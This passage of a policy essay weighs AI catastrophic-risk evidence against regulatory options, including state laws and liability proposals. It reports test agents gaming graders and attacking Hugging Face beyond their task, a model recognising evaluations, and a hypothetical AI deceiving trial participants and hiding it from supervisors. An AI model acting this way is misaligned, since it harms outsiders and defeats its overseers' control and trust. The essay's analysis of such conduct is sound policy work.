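| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
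| AI risk experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, with no new safeguards | By 2030 | Mean 21% |

Someone could consistently believe both the 21% and the 0.38%. An opponent of regulation who quotes only the superforecasters leaves out every disaster that people would survive. A supporter who quotes the 21% as a chance of mass death makes a claim the experts did not.

### A model that can break into well-protected systems

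Tests of AI models give more direct evidence about misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

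OpenAI's own rating of Astra deserves some suspicion, because a company might like to advertise how powerful its model is. But the rating also led to restrictions on OpenAI's work, which makes it more credible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous models, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as before its release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first.

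The rating measures what Astra can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for a deadly attack. A criminal would first have to get past the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If a criminal made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once would be about 59%. But the attempts might not be independent, since they could all fail for the same reason, and the criminal would still face separate software that looks for abuse.

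Even a successful break-in might kill nobody. To cause a deadly blackout, attackers would have to reach the equipment that controls the power supply and keep engineers from restoring it. Defenders can also use Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI's tests therefore support the claim that AI makes serious cyberattacks easier, but they don't show how likely one is to kill a million people.

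### Biological weapons and a trial with novices

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does not reach the company's higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The model also does not reach the higher threshold for autonomy, which concerns AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, the higher weapons threshold concerns new kinds of weapon and the lower one concerns known kinds. Known weapons can also be deadly enough to cause a catastrophe. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

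The evidence about the upper threshold is also not conclusive. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it, but said this judgment was less clear than before and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 urged Anthropic to develop new tests with other organisations, run more tests with human participants and let independent experts assess the risk.

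Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

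Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others) and got further through most of the procedures. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have made success less likely. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

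Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of AI users and 12% of the others to finish. Participants had equipment and materials ready for them, and their AI models had no safety filters, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not. But an attacker might be more skilled than the participants, or spend longer than eight weeks.

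To see what the estimated range could mean in deaths, suppose novices without AI have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills a million people, which comes to 100 expected deaths a year. If AI makes their success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 40 expected deaths a year. At 2.6 times it adds 160, and at 0.7 times it prevents 30. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the trial can't be used to estimate the real figure because it measured people's skill, not how many of them want to start an epidemic.

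Anthropic's caution about known weapons is hard to reconcile with the trial's main result. The models may have improved a great deal in the intervening year, or companies' tests may measure knowledge that beginners cannot use. Hong and colleagues give the second explanation for part of the gap between the 2025 models' high scores and their participants' results. Finding out would require repeating the trial with 2026 models. Until then, the 2025 trial does not prove that current models are harmless, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

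### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best evidence on loss of control comes from tests OpenAI ran in July 2026 to see how well its agents could hack. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it does in its products, but it meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

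Many agents had been given unsolvable tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the software that graded them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the grading worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still served the goal.

The agents did limited damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's grading software did not contain the check they were trying to defeat.

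OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much this mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

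METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says its report notes any important removals. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. However, OpenAI and METR agree on the main facts, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed it.

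The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can harm outsiders in ways their developer did not order or want. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test, so the harm clearly falls within society's jurisdiction. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and Anthropic has reported similar ones of its own.

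The attack does not show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate it for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly comforting, because a system that shuts down a hospital while trying to pass a test is as dangerous to the patients as one that does so to harm them.

Better safeguards might prevent a repetition. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the attack. OpenAI later gave its models similar tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but outside testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, so it may behave worse when it isn't being tested.

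Nobody can work out the probability of mass death from incidents like this because AI incidents, unlike asteroid impacts, are too few and too new to show how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. Suppose 50 incidents a year each do about $1 million of damage. Dozens of small incidents like these cannot show whether incidents become three times or ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage. A disaster that does a million times as much damage is six tenfold increases away, so we should expect one about every 15 years at the first rate and every 20,000 years at the second.

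### Applying the evidence to each view

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero. The risk that AI agents will break into outsiders' computers is no longer speculative in this sense, because they have already done it. AI's ability to find serious flaws in well-protected software is not speculative either. The added danger from novices using biological models might still turn out to be very small. Extinction through loss of control remains a matter of judgment, because it would take systems far more powerful than those that attacked Hugging Face, and people would have to fail to stop them.

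The change matters most to people who hold the threshold view. Those who require a definite risk could once have dismissed all talk of loss of control as theory. They must now accept that one company's agents did specific damage to another company, which is "definite" in most of the word's possible meanings. They can still deny that this damage makes extinction a definite risk, since nobody can trace a path from stolen credentials to the death of everyone. If they rely on the surveys and require a probability of at least 1 in 100, the risk qualifies on the tournament experts' estimate of 3% but not on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

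On the expected-harm view, an extinction risk of either 0.38% or 3% is high enough to justify light restrictions that reduce it appreciably, but whether a heavy restriction is justified can depend on which figure is used. Suppose a restriction would remove a tenth of the risk but do as much harm as ten million deaths. It would prevent about 3 million expected deaths if the risk is 0.38%, which is too few to justify it, and about 24 million if the risk is 3%, which is easily enough.

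Narayanan and Kapoor treat the experts' disagreement as a reason not to restrict AI. Supporters of restrictions answer that the state should be careful when experts cannot agree whether something might kill everyone. Disagreement alone supports neither conclusion, because it shows that at least some of the experts are badly wrong but not whether they are overestimating or underestimating the risk. With estimates that differ this much, whoever has the burden of proof will struggle to meet it, whether that is the state proving danger or the company proving safety.

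The cause of the disagreement matters more than its size. The tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments, with money at stake, but their views hardly moved. If one group simply had facts that the other lacked, those exchanges should have brought them closer. Their differences probably come from deeper assumptions, such as how quickly a new technology can change the world, which another survey is unlikely to settle. A state that waits for experts to agree before it acts may therefore wait indefinitely while companies go on releasing models.

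Experts agree more about who should deal with the risks. For most of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, they gave the developers of general-purpose AI a high or primary share of the responsibility, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies about as much. They rated users and the public as the most exposed but much less responsible. These ratings support asking developers for evidence of safety, because they partly reflect who has the skill and resources to reduce each risk. But they are also judgments about duty, on which AI experts have no special authority, and they are not evidence that any catastrophe is more likely.

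## Which restrictions a given risk would justify

Disagreement about the danger from AI matters much more when a state wants to ban a model than when it only wants the developer to publish test results. A needless ban could keep a new drug from patients for years, while needless publication wastes a few weeks of the developer's time. How much risk justifies coercion therefore depends on what the state wants to force people to do.

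### One model and six restrictions

Suppose a company has built a model that plans laboratory experiments. Vaccine researchers want to use it, but it might also help somebody start an epidemic that kills a million people. The state could choose among these restrictions, listed from lightest to heaviest:

- Disclosure: the company must publish the results of its safety tests.
- Record-keeping: it must check and record who asks for help with dangerous viruses, much as Mill wanted poison-sellers to record their customers.
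- Audit: it must pay outsiders to check every year whether it follows its own safety rules.
- Liability: it must pay for the damage if somebody uses the model to hurt people, however careful it was.
- Licensing: it may not release the model until an official approves.
- Prohibition: it may not release the model at all.

The table gives invented figures for what each restriction adds to the lighter ones. The harm from a restriction includes lost liberty and delayed medicines, and is expressed as the number of deaths that would be equally bad. The last two columns give the lowest probability of the epidemic at which each view would allow the restriction.

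| Restriction | Share of the original risk it removes | Added cost, in deaths | Expected-harm view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Record-keeping | 4% | 1 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Audit | 5% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Liability | 10% | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Licensing | 30% | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Prohibition | 50% | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

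On the expected-harm view, a restriction is justified if the harm it is expected to prevent is at least as great as the harm it does. Licensing would prevent 300,000 deaths if the epidemic were certain, and it does as much harm as 300 deaths, so it is justified if the chance of the epidemic is at least 1 in 1,000. If the epidemic would kill all eight billion people instead of a million, every probability in that column would fall by a factor of 8,000, and a 1 in 800,000 chance would justify a ban.

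The table compares each restriction with the next lighter one. Compared with no law at all, a ban would be worthwhile at a risk of about 1 in 190. But the lighter restrictions together remove half the risk for about a sixteenth of the ban's cost, so the reduction in the remaining risk has to justify the ban's extra cost. This is Feinberg's requirement that no other means would work equally well at a smaller sacrifice.

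The threshold view doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to justify a restriction, so a supporter could require a probability of 1 in 100 for every restriction. Then the state could not even ask for test results if the chance of the epidemic was 1 in 200. It seems more sensible to require a higher probability for a heavier restriction, as in the table. A supporter can do this without accepting the expected-harm view, because the figures in the last column stay the same whether the epidemic would kill a million people or everyone.

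The burden of proof determines which estimate to compare with these figures: the lowest credible one if the state must prove danger, and the highest if the company must prove safety. Suppose experts' estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. The four combinations then allow very different things:

| View of risk, and who must prove | Heaviest restriction allowed |
|---|---|
| Expected harm; the state must prove danger | Record-keeping |
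| Expected harm; the company must prove safety | Prohibition |
| Threshold; the state must prove danger | None |
| Threshold; the company must prove safety | Licensing |

The burden of proof can fall on different sides for different restrictions. If the state wrongly demands an audit, the company loses some money, but if it wrongly bans the model, patients may die. A reasonable compromise is to make the company prove safety to avoid disclosure, record-keeping and audits, and to make the state prove danger before it imposes anything heavier. With the same range of estimates, the expected-harm view and the threshold view then both allow audits and nothing heavier. Other estimates would give other results, but people who disagree about how much risk justifies a restriction can sometimes agree on which restrictions to impose.

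The order of the restrictions by severity isn't fixed either. For example, a licence that officials grant within a week burdens a company less than a court judgment that bankrupts it.

### How three American states define a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models, and they define it almost identically. California's law came first, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost.

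The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves out risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion partly answers Mill's worry that officials can connect almost any freedom with some crime, because a model that only repeats a chemistry textbook does not count.

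The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the same figures and phrase. All three laws quantify the severity of the harm but describe its probability only with the adjectives "foreseeable" and "material", which none of them defines.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version of the New York bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That sounds stricter than requiring a foreseeable risk, and people who hold the threshold view would presumably prefer it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature later replaced its definition of harm with California's.

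### Is an adjective good enough?

Lawmakers had a good reason not to put a number on probability. People can count the deaths after a disaster, but if the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000, a company could hire an expert who estimated the risk at 1 in 11,000. Courts already apply other standards without numbers. For example, a jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, and the judge does not tell it what percentage that means.

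The vagueness matters little in these laws because the main duties don't depend on resolving it. A developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if it used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must do this even if the model turns out to be harmless. Each developer also decides for itself when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, though it must publish how it decides and then follow its own plan.

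The same vagueness would be dangerous in a law that let an official ban any model with a "material" risk. An official who disliked the industry could call a one-in-a-billion chance material, while one who hoped to work in it could dismiss a 1-in-50 chance. Such a law should at least require the official to publish the range of estimates and say which end the decision relied on.

The word "material" also doesn't settle whether a smaller chance is enough when the harm is graver. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths might be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths is not. California's legislature leaned towards the expected-harm view when it wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this wording is in a statement of purpose, not in the definition.

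A threshold can also be badly chosen. Under all three laws, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A loss of control counts only if it injures or kills somebody, or does enough damage to qualify as a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face did neither. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met almost any of these conditions. The conditions are too strict for a duty as light as filing a report, since regulators learn about dangerous systems mainly from accidents that people survive.

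### What the three laws make companies do

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating one of its most advanced models. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company does not have to show that its model is safe.

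Illinois also requires audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had wanted annual audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement. From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor its unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but it may black out parts of it, even in the copy it gives to officials.

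The auditor checks whether the company has written the required plan and followed it, not whether its models are safe. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. If the company that built the biology model had promised only to run one test before release, it could pass by running that test, even if the test was useless.

The penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest developer that qualifies as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A follower of Mill should find laws this light easy to justify, because preventing even a little harm would make them worthwhile. But they may not prevent even that much, since a company might prefer a fine to an embarrassing disclosure.

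As of December 2026, California's law is in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies there have until 2028 to publish their plans.

Federal law could still weaken all three. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but that no federal statute overrides them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand,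 but she has not released the full text.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to handle AI matters such as fraud and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division makes sense because an epidemic that began in Utah would spread to other states. But Fiefia also objects to blocking state laws for three years. If Congress does nothing, a state law may be the only protection anyone has.

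### Paying for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Only a state's attorney general can collect the penalties under these laws, and New York's law expressly creates no right for anyone else to sue. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) instead proposes relying mainly on lawsuits by people whom AI systems have hurt.

Under current American law, people harmed by AI usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take some well-established precaution. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask this question narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would probably not ask whether a company should have released a poorly understood model at all. Weil wants courts to treat powerful AI like dynamite or a pet tiger, whose owner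 must pay for the damage even if he was careful.

This still doesn't deal with damage that nobody can pay for. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. If a company would go bankrupt after 1,000 deaths, it has no further financial reason to care whether its model might kill a million people.

Weil would therefore make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it tricks and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. A jury might conclude that a system that would do this also had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of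 the hundred victims would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss.

Followers of Mill should like much of Weil's proposal. Nobody needs an official's permission to build or release a model, and the courts step in only after it has hurt somebody. The company, which knows the model best, decides how to make it safer. Weil hopes that a company facing such costs would wait six months for better tools if it thought a release had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Unlike Soares's apocalypse insurance, Weil's proposal charges nothing for a model that never does harm.

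However, almost all of the $2 billion is for deaths that never happened, so a jury has to estimate a probability that experts dispute. An estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce the award to $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would raise it to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. He also thinks that juries' mistakes are acceptable as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. But juries will probably lean toward larger awards when the defendant is a rich company and the victims are in the room.

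American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they read the Constitution as limiting how far these damages may exceed the victims' actual losses. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the actual losses. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not a constitutional limit.

### If no small disaster comes first

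The proposal depends on small disasters happening much more often than large ones. Weil gives the example of 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, which would let courts charge for a harm 1,000 times as large as a company can pay for at once. If a company can pay at most $10 billion, courts could charge for $10 trillion in harm, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, they could charge for only $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. To charge fully for human extinction, they would need a ratio of eight million to one.

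The dozens of incidents METR has documented, including the attack on Hugging Face, suggest that AI agents often cause small accidents first. Hugging Face could have been the first company to test Weil's idea in court, by suing OpenAI for the damage to its servers and for the worse damage the agents might have done. But a terrorist who tries to make a virus with a model and fails may injure nobody, which would leave nobody with grounds to sue. And an AI system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would produce no near misses.

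Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In Weil's example, the developer could train its system never to lie to volunteers in drug trials. That would protect the developer from lawsuits like this one, but the system might still deceive people about something more important.

Weil acknowledges these problems. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new medicines. But a state can't easily tell when near misses are too rare. If five years pass without a serious accident, the systems may be safe, or they may be dangerous in a way that gives no warning.

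He also suggests that the law could require developers to buy more insurance for more capable models before releasing them. A company that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough money to cover itself, could not release its model. This would help even if no accident came first, but it gives up much of what made liability attractive to a follower of Mill, because it is still a licence, even though an insurer grants it instead of an official.

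### Why an opponent of regulation would regulate catastrophes

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, opposes almost all AI regulation. In his 2026 essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional, he rejects pauses and bans and doubts that AI will kill everyone. But he supports state action against catastrophes that people could cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants.

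Ball thinks that protecting people from attack is one of the main reasons for having a state, and that companies have too little reason to do it themselves. If criminals used one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic could lose no more than its own value, which was about $800 billion when Ball wrote. If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be $5 billion, but Anthropic would have a financial reason to worry about only $800 million of it.

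His most unusual argument is that regulation could protect people from the state. He expects the government's security agencies to notice that AI can be used as a weapon, and he fears they will then try to keep it for themselves. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will only delay this briefly. He would rather give the state a narrow role now, with private organisations standing between it and the companies.

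This is a practical argument, but it carries the risk that a government with a narrow power over AI may find it easier to take a wider one. Ball would answer that the government will step in anyway, which is plausible for a technology that can hack into power stations.

Ball's distinction between misuse and extinction fits the threshold view. He accepts the danger of misuse because there is already evidence that AI systems could help attackers, and he doubts the danger of extinction because he has seen no comparable evidence for it. But nobody misused OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, and the agents were not trying to kill or enslave anyone. If such agents blacked out a city while trying to pass a test, the disaster would fit neither category. His argument about incentives would still apply, since a company bankrupted by the damage would lose no more if its own system caused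 it than if a criminal did.

### Where the risk is

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, agrees with Ball that the risks are real, but thinks people should first ask where they come from. He argues that most of the danger comes from particular things a model can do and who can get it to do them, not from the model existing. Policymakers who treat AI as a single thing can use any danger to justify controlling all of it.

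He criticises a proposal for private verifiers, which resemble the organisations Ball wants. The state would set safety goals, and licensed private firms would check whether AI systems met them. Companies that joined voluntarily could gain a better reputation and some protection from lawsuits. Stout points out that these verifiers would need access to company secrets, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. The state would still be in charge but would act through new intermediaries. The verifiers would also depend on fees from the companies they judge, as credit-rating agencies do.

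The complaint about fees also applies to the audits in Illinois. The law there stops a company from paying more for a favorable report, but the company still chooses its auditor every year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Stout suggests that companies could instead check the identity of anyone who wants to use a model's most dangerous abilities, as banks check their customers, and watch for suspicious use. He argues that this approach acts where misuse happens, though he doesn't claim it is certainly right. Suppose ten million people use the biology model, and 5,000 of them want help with dangerous viruses. Identity checks would inconvenience those 5,000 people, while a licensing delay would affect all ten million. The checks would also leave defenders free to use AI against attackers, which Stout thinks is essential.

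If it works, this is the better remedy for misuse, because it prevents harm while restricting liberty much less. But someone must first find out which abilities are dangerous, which usually requires testing the whole model. Identity checks also do little to prevent loss of control, because an honest customer may be using the agent that goes wrong.

These precautions do not work at all for a model that anyone can download. A shopkeeper can ask for a customer's name because the customer has to come to the shop for more arsenic, but someone who has copied the biology model never has to come back to the company. If its help with viruses is too dangerous to give to strangers, the company has to either remove that ability before publishing the model or not publish it.
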